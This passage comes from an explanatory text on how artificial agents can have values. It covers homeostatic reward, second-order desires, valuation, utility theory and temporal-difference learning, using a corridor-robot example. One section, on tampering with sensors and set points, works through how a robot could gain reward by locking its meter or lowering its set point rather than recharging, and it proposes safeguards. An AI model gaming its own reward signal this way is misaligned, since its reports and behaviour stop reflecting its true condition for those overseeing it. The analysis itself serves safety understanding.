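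In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013) tested an agent with several needs. Its nutrition and stamina ran down over time and its restlessness built up, giving it drives of hunger, fatigue and curiosity. The agent wandered through a simulated world until it met an object, then chose whether to eat, rest or interact. It learned by an actor-critic method, in which an "actor" scores the available actions and a "critic" predicts future reward. The method uses errors in the critic's predictions to correct both.

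The reward was the fall in drive divided by the drive that remained, adjusted for how often the agent met objects. Dividing by the remaining drive makes a meal most rewarding when it brings the agent close to satiety. On Keramati and Gutkin's curve, by contrast, the same meal is most rewarding to the hungriest agent. Both rewards depend on the agent's condition, but they would favour different orders of eating and resting.

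Cos and colleagues ran the agent 20 times in each of three environments. In the ideal one, every object allowed all three behaviours. In the abundant one, every object allowed interaction and either eating or resting. In the scarce one, each object allowed only one behaviour, and the agent met an object about once every ten steps. After training, the agent needed an average of 11 behaviours to go from depleted to satisfied in the ideal environment, which was the minimum possible. It needed 18 in the abundant environment and 26 in the scarce one.

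The agent also learned to choose differently in different environments. In the ideal environment, its choices matched its most urgent drive 72 per cent of the time, up from about 20 per cent at the start, and in the abundant environment they matched about 65 per cent of the time. They could not match perfectly because the agent chose at random a fifth of the time to explore. When resources were scarce, it mostly took whatever the nearest object offered. This is sensible because a hungry agent that refuses to rest at a shelter may still not find food for a long time.

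These results show that one learning method can produce different priorities in different environments. Cos and colleagues report no comparison run with a fixed reward, so the results don't show that a reward based on internal drives works better. They also set the adjustment for scarcity by hand in each environment, so the agent didn't have to work out how plentiful resources were.

In both simulations, the agent's condition affects its reward but not its abilities. A real robot with a weak battery may move slowly or see poorly. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls an agent vulnerable if it finds it harder to look after itself as its condition gets worse. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) proposes building artificial agents that are both vulnerable and mortal. A mortal agent can enter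 a state in which its actions have no effect and from which it cannot recover by itself.

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that such an agent would need to preserve its options as well as its current condition. They measure these options as empowerment, the agent's capacity to influence which of many future states comes about. With 10 units of charge, the robot in cell 3 can reach every cell. With one unit it can reach only cell 2 or 4, and with none it has no empowerment. To protect its empowerment over a long period, an agent would have to learn how its world works, which they expect to help it cope with unfamiliar situations.

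Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect the agent to care for others. Other agents can increase or reduce its options, so keeping them in good condition is often useful to it. It may come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself. They offer an argument for this and outline a reinforcement-learning framework for examining it. The weakest part of the argument is the step from usefulness to care. They say that restricting others for short-term gain is "frequently maladaptive", which leaves cases where it benefits the agent. The argument also provides no reason for the agent to help someone who can do nothing for it, such as a patient in the eldercare settings they have in mind.

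### Standards for conduct

Feedback can regulate what an agent does as well as the condition it is in. Suppose the corridor robot monitors whether it is blocking a fire door and moves if it is. The variable being regulated is now a feature of the robot's conduct, and the set point is a rule. Unlike the motor limiter described earlier, this rule is part of how the robot chooses.

People have many such standards, and Carver and Scheier's loops can be nested, with a loop for each level of goal. In Muraven's example, someone texts a new acquaintance in order to make a friend, and wants a friend in order to feel connected to others. If the acquaintance does not reply, the person drops that plan but still wants a friend, and tries someone else. Higher goals should therefore be harder to abandon than lower ones. The robot keeps its motors at the right speed in order to reach cell 5, and goes to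 cell 5 in order to deliver the parcel. If something blocks the corridor, it should give up its target speed long before it gives up the delivery.

Muraven adds two mechanisms that a simple hierarchy lacks. People monitor how quickly they are progressing as well as how far they have to go, and feel good or bad accordingly. They also tire of suppressing their other goals, so even a pleasant activity eventually gives way to something else. Muraven recommends building similar fatigue into artificial agents to stop them from pursuing one goal obsessively. Psychologists dispute whether self-control runs down with use, but an engineer could build in fatigue either way. The drawback is that the robot might abandon a delivery halfway because it has spent too long on deliveries.

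Every standard so far concerns an outcome or an action. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people also have desires about their desires. He compared two drug addicts who both want the drug and also want to stop. One sides with his desire to stop and wants to act on it. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. Wanting to act on a desire is also different from merely wanting to have it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug in order to understand his patients, but doesn't want to act on it.

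A robot that goes left or right depending on which has the higher predicted value resembles Frankfurt's wanton. Its engineers could add a second process that reduces the weight given to charging whenever trips to the charger interrupt too many deliveries. But this process changes the weight only to get more parcels delivered, which is an ordinary goal about outcomes. To differ from a wanton in Frankfurt's sense, the robot needs a standard for what should move it, for example that a low battery should never be its reason for ignoring someone who needs help.

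In *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, Yamada (2025) also proposes a second level. A weakly autonomous system chooses how to pursue goals set by others, while a strongly autonomous one can revise its own goals and how it evaluates actions. This is not quite Frankfurt's second level either, since an agent could rewrite its goals at random, or because the new ones were easier, without caring which goals moved it to act.

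Having values, as defined here, requires only the first level. A dog can care whether its owner comes home without having any view about that desire, and a robot can use standards to rank outcomes and guide its choices without ever evaluating those standards. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire, so being higher in the hierarchy doesn't explain why it should have more authority. The second level matters more for whether an agent endorses its values and whether it will keep them once it can change them.

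### Whether only living things can have values

A stronger objection is that neither level is enough, because a machine has nothing at stake. Heylighen argues that values come from autopoiesis, or self-production. A living thing continuously makes and replaces its own parts, and it dies if this process stops. Because the process is fragile, some events help it and others threaten it, which Heylighen considers the origin of good and bad. The distinction applies even to a cell membrane, which lets food in and keeps toxins out. Evolution then added internal substitutes for natural selection, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill the animal.

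On this account, AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". They produce answers for other people rather than producing themselves. Heylighen observes that if the power failed at a data centre, the AI would just stop and do nothing to restore it. The enactive tradition in cognitive science, which explains minds by the activity of living bodies, takes a similar view. In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo argued within this tradition that self-production alone only distinguishes life from death. He argued that for some conditions to be better than others for an organism, it must also detect that it is approaching its limits and respond.

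The corridor robot meets that further condition in a simple way, by monitoring its charge and returning to the charger. Heylighen's point about the data centre therefore does not apply to it. But it still doesn't make its own battery, and an engineer can revive it after it goes flat. In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) think an artificial body can be enough. They propose grounding a robot's values in its own "physiology" of essential variables and simulated hormones.

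In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin argues against a closely related claim, that only living, self-maintaining systems can have experiences that feel good or bad. He points out that animals have such experiences about external events, such as reproduction. He also argues that non-living systems can copy the internal processes behind these experiences, and that conscious experience depends on what happens inside a system. His last point is specific to consciousness, but the first two also apply to values.

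Reproduction is an awkward case for the argument from self-production. A Pacific salmon dies after spawning, so self-maintenance can't be what makes spawning good for it. Heylighen can reply that he counts reproduction as part of the same process and that natural selection favoured it. But that reply relies largely on the history of selection, and he himself describes reinforcement learning as a faster form of trial-and-error selection. The remaining difference is that evolution favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, while developers favour systems that are useful to other people. It is not obvious why a standard shaped by usefulness to others can't belong to the system that has it, since people breed sheepdogs to be useful and the dogs still seem to care about herding.

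Butlin's point about copying leads to a harder disagreement about whether values require something to be at stake. Consider two robots with the same control program. One permanently loses its memory if its battery runs out. The other secretly runs on mains power and has a fake battery meter that counts down and resets at the charger. As long as both always return in time, they behave identically and the same processes occur inside them. Both have the same values if values depend on those processes, but only the first could have values if something must be at stake. Heylighen would reject the first robot too, because it doesn't produce itself. No test of the robots' behaviour can settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the word "values" should cover. Both sides can agree that what the robots will do next depends on their control program.

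### Tampering with sensors and set points

The robot with the fake meter illustrates the practical problem that an agent regulates its condition only as its sensors measure it. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths but not one that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain estimates the benefit of water from its taste and feel, without waiting for the thirst to subside. The estimate can be wrong, which would explain why animals seek out saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

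One model of overeating adds a constant bonus, T, for tasty food. When the drive is the error squared, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount the food contributes, or underestimating the internal state by that amount. If a designer gives the robot a bonus of 20 for each charge of five units, it will accept a charge at levels up to 9 instead of 7, as if its set point were 12 instead of 10. An engineer who sees only this behaviour cannot tell whether the cause is the bonus, a higher set point or a meter that reads two units too low.

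An agent that can alter its own sensor has a much bigger problem, because it may earn more reward by changing the reading than by correcting its condition. Suppose the robot is in cell 4 with 4 units of charge, and its drive is the simple error. Returning to the charger takes three steps, with rewards of −1, −1 and +8, for a discounted total of 4.58 at γ = 0.9. If the robot could instead lock its meter at 10, its measured drive would fall from 6 to 0 at once, for a reward of 6. There would be no later penalties, because the meter would never show a low battery again. The proof that maximising reward minimises deviations still holds, but only for deviations in the reading.

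Lowering the set point to 4 would also earn 6 points immediately. A set point can reasonably change, though. Yoshida and colleagues note that the theory can include set points that change with circumstances, as when a robot aims for a higher charge before a long trip. The problem is rewarding the agent for the change itself. One safeguard is to judge any proposed change by the current set point. If that is 10 units, a future in which the robot aims for only 4 is a bad one, so the robot has no reason to make the change. To judge this way, it must be able to predict its actual charge, not just the error it will calculate afterwards. Yamada's strongly autonomous agent would need a similar safeguard, because an agent that can revise its goals can also make them trivially easy.

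Sensors are harder to protect, because the meter is the robot's only source of information about its charge. Muraven recommends feedback that is hard to ignore, resists change and has no easy substitute, and notes that people sometimes bypass their own feedback with drugs. Even if an engineer sealed the meter so that the robot could not alter it, the robot might still find a way to raise the reading. Many meters estimate charge from voltage, which recovers slightly when the motors stop, so the robot might learn to pause whenever its battery is low.

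## Assigning better and worse to outcomes

A robot that has goals and monitors its own charge also needs a way to assign better and worse to whole outcomes. In cell 3 with 5 units left, for example, it must either deliver the parcel late or run out of charge on the way home. Krude (2025), in *Valuation*, argues that having a goal is enough for valuation, because states nearer the goal are better and states further away are worse. That works for one goal at a time, but the robot has two, and its distance from each doesn't determine whether a late parcel is worse than a flat battery.

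### Valuation and the selection problem

In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) argues that minds assign better and worse to outcomes all the time. She defines valuation as a subpersonal process that attributes reward and predicted value to things, relative to a goal and a context. "Subpersonal" means that a mechanism does this without the person having to make a judgement. Coffee is valuable in the morning to someone who wants a productive day, but not late at night to someone who wants to sleep, and some people don't find it rewarding at all. The things a mind values include objects, actions, policies, feelings and moods.

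An agent can assign value after an outcome, as when a reward raises the value of the steps that led to it. It can also change the value of an option as soon as it learns something relevant. If a traveller in London learns that an interchange station is under renovation, their usual route through it loses value before they have had a bad journey.

For Haas, the function of valuation is to solve the "selection problem" of choosing among competing alternatives. Besides choosing actions, a mind has to select what to look at, what to remember and which computations to run.

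Her most surprising evidence comes from binocular rivalry, which occurs when an experimenter shows each eye a different picture. People see the two pictures alternately, and one may dominate by appearing first or staying longer. A picture that experimenters have associated with a reward tends to dominate, but if they have associated it with a punishment, the other picture tends to dominate instead. Both kinds of association make a picture equally informative, so if only information mattered, both should help it dominate. Valuation seems to affect what people see, even though they aren't deliberately choosing.

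Haas also cites Parkinson's disease, which damages the brain's reward system. People are better at remembering to do something later if they expect money for it. If valuation is responsible for this, Parkinson's should impair this kind of memory. Most of the studies she cites find that it does, though some do not. This is weaker evidence than the rivalry experiments, because Parkinson's also impairs planning and other forms of mental control, which could explain the forgetting.

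Haas concludes that minds evaluate states of affairs as well as representing them. She considers two stronger theses but accepts neither. The first is that valuation guides *all* selection in the mind. A single counterexample would refute it, and she expects some exist, because evolution produces messy minds with by-products that have little to do with valuation. The second is that evaluation is prior to perception and thought, so that we have the memories and beliefs we do because of what we assess as better or worse. On this view, memories of a traumatic event may be so detailed because it isn't yet clear which details will matter later. Haas finds the idea appealing but thinks it is unfalsifiable, since a theorist can describe almost any behaviour as maximising reward. Her weaker thesis could be shown to be false if researchers found enough cases of selection without valuation.

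### What brains can teach a designer

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, a report on one of her seminars, Haas thinks that findings about minds can give computer scientists new ideas for designing artificial agents. Any agent with more than one available action, artificial or not, has the selection problem. Her solution, valuation, carries over to artificial agents less easily. Evidence from brains shows that valuation is one way to solve the problem, but a lookup table with 80 entries also selects actions without ranking anything.

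The evidence is also partly circular when applied to machines. Haas argues that brains work somewhat like reinforcement learners. But a reinforcement learner has a reward function because someone wrote one, so we don't need evidence from brains to show that it has one.

An agent can use values to choose computations as well as movements. Suppose the corridor robot has time to check its battery or process a camera image, but not both. It could assign a value to each computation, giving the battery check a low value just after charging and a high value when the last reading was 5.

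### When an ordering is enough

Haas's definition leaves open whether "better" has to come in amounts. With exactly 5 units of charge, the robot in cell 3 can manage with an ordering. Its designer might rank the outcomes like this:

1. The parcel is on time and the robot gets back to the charger.
2. The parcel is late and the robot gets back to the charger.
3. The parcel is on time and the robot is stranded.

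Going right leads to the third outcome and going left to the second, so the robot goes left.

Now suppose the meter is imprecise, and a reading of 5 is equally likely to mean 5 units or 6. With 6 units, the robot could make the delivery and just reach the charger. Going right is now an even gamble between the best outcome and the worst, while going left guarantees the middle one. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the gamble is worth 0.5. The robot should then go left if the middle outcome is worth 0.6, but right if it is worth 0.4. Both values fit the same ordering, so the ordering isn't enough to determine which way the robot should go.

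Turning the ranks into scores doesn't settle the choice either, because the result depends on which scores are used. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, the gamble and the sure outcome are equal. With 9, 2 and 1, the gamble is better, since it averages 5 and the sure outcome scores 2. With 9, 8 and 1, the gamble still averages 5, but the sure outcome is better because it scores 8.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

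Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences determine such numbers. Their theorem is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. An outcome that is sure to happen is a lottery that gives it a probability of 1. The theorem's four axioms are the first four of Bowling and colleagues' conditions for reward, applied to lotteries. Completeness and transitivity mean that the agent ranks all lotteries consistently. Continuity means that any lottery ranked between two others is exactly as good as some mixture of them. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order.

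An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

where p₁ is the probability of outcome o₁, and so on. The only freedom left is to multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant.

In the proof, continuity means that the late parcel is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, say one with a 0.6 chance of the best. Independence means that the agent can swap the late parcel for that gamble in any lottery. An even chance of the late parcel or the best outcome therefore becomes a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 chance of the best outcome. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

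The theorem does not show that a coherent agent calculates utilities. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, recall the economist Milton Friedman's comparison with a skilled billiards player, who plays as if he had mastered geometry but may know none. The theorem also doesn't determine which outcomes an agent should prefer, since a robot that ranked being stranded above everything else could satisfy all four axioms. And the late parcel's utility of 0.6 mixes how good that outcome is with how much the agent dislikes gambling.

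People often break the axioms. In a problem from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of $1 million too. Some theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake, and others that the axiom is too strict.

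A utility function also needs a set of outcomes to score. *Values* points out that the outcomes must come from the agent's model of the world, which is incomplete and changes as the agent learns. When the model changes, the old scores may no longer apply to anything, a problem researchers call an ontological crisis. A mild version occurs when the designer splits the corridor robot's states by whether it is carrying a parcel, because each old score then covers two situations.

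### One scale or several

Utility puts everything an agent cares about on one scale. Neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices, call this scale a common currency. The alternative is a separate scale for each goal, as in the vector rewards described earlier.

An agent that values ten kinds of goods on a common scale needs ten numbers, while an agent that stores an exchange rate for every pair needs 45. The exchange rates could also contradict one another. If a parcel is worth three units of charge and a unit of charge is worth two minutes of delay, a parcel has to be worth six minutes. If a designer separately sets that rate at four, the agent will lose out in a series of trades. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, adds that trade-offs must change when a good changes, for example when a food no longer provides its usual benefit.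 The agent would then have to revise one number on a common scale, but nine of the 45 exchange rates.

A common scale loses the breakdown behind each total. Suppose one policy delivers 30 parcels a month and strands the robot twice, while another delivers 26 and never strands it. If being stranded is as bad as losing one parcel, the totals are 28 and 26. If the engineer later decides that it is as bad as losing five, the totals become 20 and 26. An agent that stored parcels and strandings separately can switch policies immediately, while one that stored only the totals has to relearn its forecasts.

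But separate scales don't produce a choice by themselves unless one option is at least as good on every scale. Hayden and Niv mention someone who compares flats feature by feature and takes the one that wins on most counts. This avoids exchange rates, but it can go wrong with just three flats:

| Flat | Price | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| B | Middle | Best | Worst |
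| C | Worst | Middle | Best |

A beats B on price and location, B beats C on price and size, and C beats A on size and location. If an agent prefers whichever option wins on more of these criteria, its preferences are circular, so no utility function can represent them.

A strict order of priority avoids the circle, but if charge always comes first, one extra unit of charge outweighs any number of deliveries. The designer could soften the rule by ignoring differences of less than two units of charge, but then circles can reappear. For example, suppose three options leave the robot with 5 units and three deliveries, 6 units and two deliveries, or 7 units and one delivery. The first beats the second and the second beats the third on deliveries, but the third beats the first on charge.

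As a compromise, an agent can store separate forecasts and combine them on a common scale only when it has to choose. This preserves the individual forecasts and still lets the agent compare its options, but it uses more memory and requires more computation for each choice.

### Whether brains use a common scale

Many neuroeconomists think the brain values different things on a common scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) summarises evidence that activity in the striatum and the lower part of the frontal lobes reflects the worth of very different rewards, including money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. In one study, activity in part of this frontal region tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for attractive faces. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, asked people in a scanner to choose between a safe option and a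 lottery, which they either saw or heard. A program trained to read the lottery's subjective value from brain activity on the visual trials could also read it on the auditory trials, and vice versa.

Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain normally computes values, by which they mean numbers for the worth of items on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on the alternatives. They accept that people may be able to work out such a number when they need one, but argue that most choices don't require it. A thirsty person doesn't need to work out the value of an orange and a car to know which one will quench their thirst. Shoppers also spend more time comparing brands of tuna than the savings are worth, which is odd if their brains already measure time and money on one scale.

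People can often choose by simple rules instead. Someone using the priority heuristic compares the smallest possible gains first, then their probabilities, then the largest gains, and stops at the first big difference. In Allais's first choice, the smallest gains are $1 million and nothing, so they pick the certain million. In his second, the smallest gain is nothing in both options, and its probabilities of 90 and 89 per cent are too close to decide the choice, so they compare the largest gains and pick the $5 million gamble. Together, these choices form the pattern that violates independence, and neither requires calculating the overall value of any option.

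Bees show that a system can choose well even if no part of it measures overall value. Nest sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to a swarm, but each scout checks only three or four of them, and checks them poorly. Scouts that find a good site signal its quality to the others, and scouts backing different sites then compete for supporters until one site wins. A researcher recording the scouts' signals would find that they correlate with the site's value, although no bee had calculated it.

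Hayden and Niv suspect that brain recordings mislead researchers in a similar way. In an early study of monkeys, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Their response looks more like the result of comparing the rewards than a fixed value used to compare them, although other studies have found more stable responses. Experiments on people also suggest that they learn relative values. In one, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the option that rewarded less often and the one that punished less often, they tended to choose the one that punished less often. Hayden and Niv think this shows that people had learned what to choose without learning what each option was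 worth. But people would also choose this way if they had learned each option's value relative to the average of its pair.

They propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a common scale, a new combination of two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice should produce about the same activity as a single offer of 0.10. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tried this. Experiments that interfere with the brain haven't settled the matter either. Many researchers locate economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that electrically stimulating this region can bias choices, but that damaging or inactivating it has had conflicting effects. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, write that simple choices don't depend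 on the region when the chooser has already experienced the values directly.

Sripada concedes that someone using a heuristic doesn't choose directly by overall value, but replies that they must first select a heuristic. In experiments he cites, a model that learns the benefit of each strategy minus the time it takes explained people's selections better than simpler models did. He also argues that a common scale can produce inconsistent choices. Suppose employers are evenly split between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who works harder. Adding a near-copy of A draws employers mostly from A. One would expect this if people's attention moves between the two qualities while they add up the advantages on a common scale, because A and the copy share the advantage when people think about personality, while B alone has the advantage when they think about work ethic.

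An agent can use a common scale and still violate the axioms, or satisfy them without using one. The theorem requires only that someone could construct such a scale from the agent's preferences, although *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) describes a common scale as mathematically necessary for consistent choice. A table of choices copied from a perfectly coherent agent would produce the same choices without containing any scale.

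The dispute leaves most of Haas's weaker thesis intact, because judging something better or worse doesn't require a universal scale. However, if simple rules account for much of what minds select, those rules may be the counterexamples she said could refute it. For artificial agents, Hayden and Niv accept that reinforcement learning requires a common scale of reward, since the learner has to add up rewards of different kinds. An agent may therefore need a common scale during training even if its finished policy doesn't use one.

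### Why preferences are not enough

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argues that preferences are too thin to define human values. The standard theory treats a preference as a black box that takes in the state of the agent and the world and outputs a decision. This suits economists, who can model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it, but Sotala thinks AI systems that have to learn what people value need to know those reasons.

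Inner conflict can make people's choices a poor guide to what they prefer. In a test called "Less Is More", children point to one of two trays and receive the treats on the other one. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. From their choices alone, we might conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Preferences also don't distinguish wanting from liking, which depend on different brain processes, so a compulsion can look the same as something a person enjoys. And a black-box model of a person doesn't explain how their values might change.

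Sotala's best example of a new situation is the arrival of aeroplanes. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height, which would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress therefore made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Limiting ownership did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. Someone who knew that people preferred ownership to extend upwards indefinitely, but not why, could not have worked that out.

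Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that carry a positive or negative feeling. A machine could group situations by reward. When DQN, an Atari-playing program, learned Space Invaders, its internal representations placed game states for which it predicted similar future rewards close together, even some that looked different on the screen. The feeling is harder to apply to a machine, because Sotala means one that someone experiences. He admits that his proposal is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

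The objection to bare preferences doesn't depend on his alternative. Suppose two corridor robots always go left from cell 3 when they have 5 units of charge. One ranks outcomes by how much charge it will have, and the other simply ranks being in cell 1 above being stranded. An engineer then installs a second charger in cell 5. The first robot can now go right, deliver its parcel on time and recharge there, while the second still goes back to cell 1 with the parcel undelivered. The engineer could not have told the robots apart by their earlier choices.

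## Predicting value before the outcome arrives

Both robots rank outcomes, but most of their steps earn no immediate reward, so without forecasts they would reach a good outcome only by luck.

Learning from an outcome is difficult when it arrives long after the action that caused it. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a rat in a maze that takes a wrong turn and discovers the mistake many steps later, at a dead end. The rat has to work out which turn was wrong, which researchers call the temporal credit assignment problem. An agent can solve it by keeping a forecast of future reward for every situation and treating a turn as bad as soon as the forecast drops.

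### Value functions and the Bellman equation

To keep the numbers small, suppose the robot has plenty of charge, earns 1 point for delivering its parcel in cell 5, and ends its trip there. Its state is then just its cell. Let G be the discounted total of its rewards from now on. The state-value function is

v_π(s) = E_π[G | s]

In words, the value of state s under policy π (pi) is the expected total, E[G], given that the agent starts in s and follows π. The action-value function is

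q_π(s, a) = E_π[G | s, a]

This is the expected total given that the agent starts in s, takes action a first, and follows π after that.

If the policy is "always step right" and γ is 0.9, cell 4 has a value of 1, cell 3 has 0.9, cell 2 has 0.81 and cell 1 has 0.729. In cell 3, stepping right has an action value of 0.9, and stepping left has 0.729 because it makes the robot arrive two steps later. A robot that stores action values can pick the action with the larger number. A robot that stores only state values must also know which cell each step leads to, but it has half as many numbers to learn.

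The values of neighbouring states depend on one another, because the total from now on is the next reward plus the discounted total from the next state. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, averages this over everything that could happen:

v_π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ₍s′, r₎ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ v_π(s′)]

Its parts read as follows:

- v_π(s): the value of state s under policy π
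- Σₐ: add up over every action a
- π(a | s): the probability that the policy picks a in state s
- Σ₍s′, r₎: add up over every possible next state s′ ("s prime") and reward r
- p(s′, r | s, a): the probability of reaching s′ and receiving r after taking a in s
- r + γ v_π(s′): the reward plus the discounted value of the next state

Suppose the robot's wheels slip on one step in ten and leave it where it was. For cell 4, the equation becomes v(4) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × v(4), so v(4) is about 0.989. For cell 3, it becomes v(3) = 0.9 × 0.9 × v(4) + 0.1 × 0.9 × v(3), so v(3) is about 0.880. Anyone who knows all the probabilities can solve one such equation for each state. A robot that is new to the corridor doesn't know how often its wheels slip, so it has to learn the values some other way.

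### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference learning needs no probabilities. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) for each state and corrects it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "becomes", and α (alpha) is the learning rate, which is above 0 and at most 1. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which includes the reward the agent has just received. The procedure is:

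1. Take the action that the policy picks in the current state.
2. Observe the reward and the next state.
3. Add the reward to the discounted estimate for the next state, and subtract the old estimate for the state just left.
4. Move the old estimate by a fraction α of that error.
5. Continue from the next state until the trip ends.

Here are the robot's first three trips from cell 3 to cell 5, with α at 0.5, γ at 0.9, no slipping and all estimates starting at 0. The value of cell 5 stays at 0 because the trip ends there.

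| Trip | Step | Error: r + γV(s′) − V(s) | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | V(3) = 0 |
| 1 | 4 to 5 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 | V(4) = 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 to 4 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | V(3) = 0.225 |
| 2 | 4 to 5 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | V(4) = 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 to 4 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45 | V(3) = 0.45 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 | V(4) = 0.875 |

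On the first trip, the robot learns nothing about cell 3, because its estimate for cell 4 is still 0 when it gets there. On the second trip, cell 4 has a positive estimate, so the estimate for cell 3 rises by half of the discounted amount. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) explains that if predicted value suddenly rises and the agent could have foreseen the rise, it had undervalued the earlier states. With more trips, the estimate for cell 4 approaches 1, halving the remaining gap each time, and the estimate for cell 3 approaches 0.9.

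### Learning from the final result

An alternative, called a Monte Carlo method, is to wait until the trip is over and then move each estimate towards the total that actually followed. In the corridor, this works better at first. The total from cell 3 is 0.9 on every trip, so the estimate for cell 3 rises to 0.45, 0.675 and then 0.7875 over three trips, while temporal-difference learning reaches only 0.45 by the third.

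An agent that waits for the outcome learns nothing until the end. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home. After 25 minutes they are stuck in traffic and expect another 25. They already know that the first estimate was too low. A temporal-difference learner would correct it at once, while a Monte Carlo learner has to remember the whole journey and wait until it gets home. If a task never ends, a Monte Carlo learner never gets the final result it needs.

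Temporal-difference learning also reuses what the agent has learned about places it has visited. Suppose that after its three trips the robot starts from cell 2 for the first time and steps into cell 3. Its estimate for cell 2 immediately rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.20, even if the robot breaks down before delivering anything.

Temporal-difference learning is more useful when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose the robot has passed through cell 4 on ten trips and delivered on eight of them, because someone had blocked the delivery point on the other two. One of the failed trips was the robot's only trip from a side door that opens into cell 4. A learner that uses only final results gives the side door a value of 0. A temporal-difference learner that replays its records until the estimates settle gives cell 4 a value of 0.8 and the side door 0.72. The estimate of 0.72 is more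 sensible than 0 if the side door has nothing to do with the blockage. If trips from the side door fail more often for some reason that the robot's state doesn't record, 0.72 is too high, and final results would eventually show this.

### Stored estimates and models

Both methods are model-free, meaning the agent stores value estimates and looks them up when it chooses. A model-based agent instead learns where each action leads and what reward it brings, then works out the values when it needs them.

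A model can greatly reduce the experience the robot needs. The corridor has only eight moves, and once the robot has tried each one, it can calculate the exact value of every cell for any reward the designer chooses. If its wheels slip, it needs more tries to estimate how often, but it still doesn't have to relearn every value by making deliveries.

Using a model saves experience but takes more computation. Solving the Bellman equations directly for *n* states takes roughly *n*³ operations and a table of up to *n*² transition probabilities for each action. For the 160 states of a robot that tracks its cell, charge and parcel, that is about 4 million operations and 25,600 entries per action. Looking ahead from the current state instead takes no less computation for long plans, since two actions at each of ten steps already give 1,024 sequences. By contrast, a temporal-difference learner stores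 one number per state and corrects it with a line of arithmetic.

The methods also differ in how quickly they adapt. Suppose deliveries to cell 5 stop earning a point after the third trip. On the next trip, the model-free robot's estimate for cell 3 rises from 0.45 to about 0.62, because cell 4's estimate is still 0.875 when the robot steps into it. Cell 4's estimate then drops to about 0.44, but cell 3's doesn't fall until the following trip. A model-based robot that learns of the change can recalculate both values as 0 before taking another step. Psychologists use a similar delay in the devaluation test to find out which method an animal relies on.

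A model-based agent adapts quickly only if its model is right. If someone locks a door that a robot's model marks as open, the robot will keep planning routes through it until it corrects the model. Many systems combine planning with stored estimates of value. A chess program, for example, can search several moves ahead and then use a stored estimate to score the positions it reaches, so it doesn't have to search to the end of the game.

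Animals also seem to use more than one method. Haas notes that researchers have used the differences between these algorithms to distinguish habit-based from goal-directed decisions. These researchers add a third, Pavlovian system of unlearned responses, such as licking at water. An animal with only this system would do useful things without having learned to predict anything.

### Prediction errors in the brain

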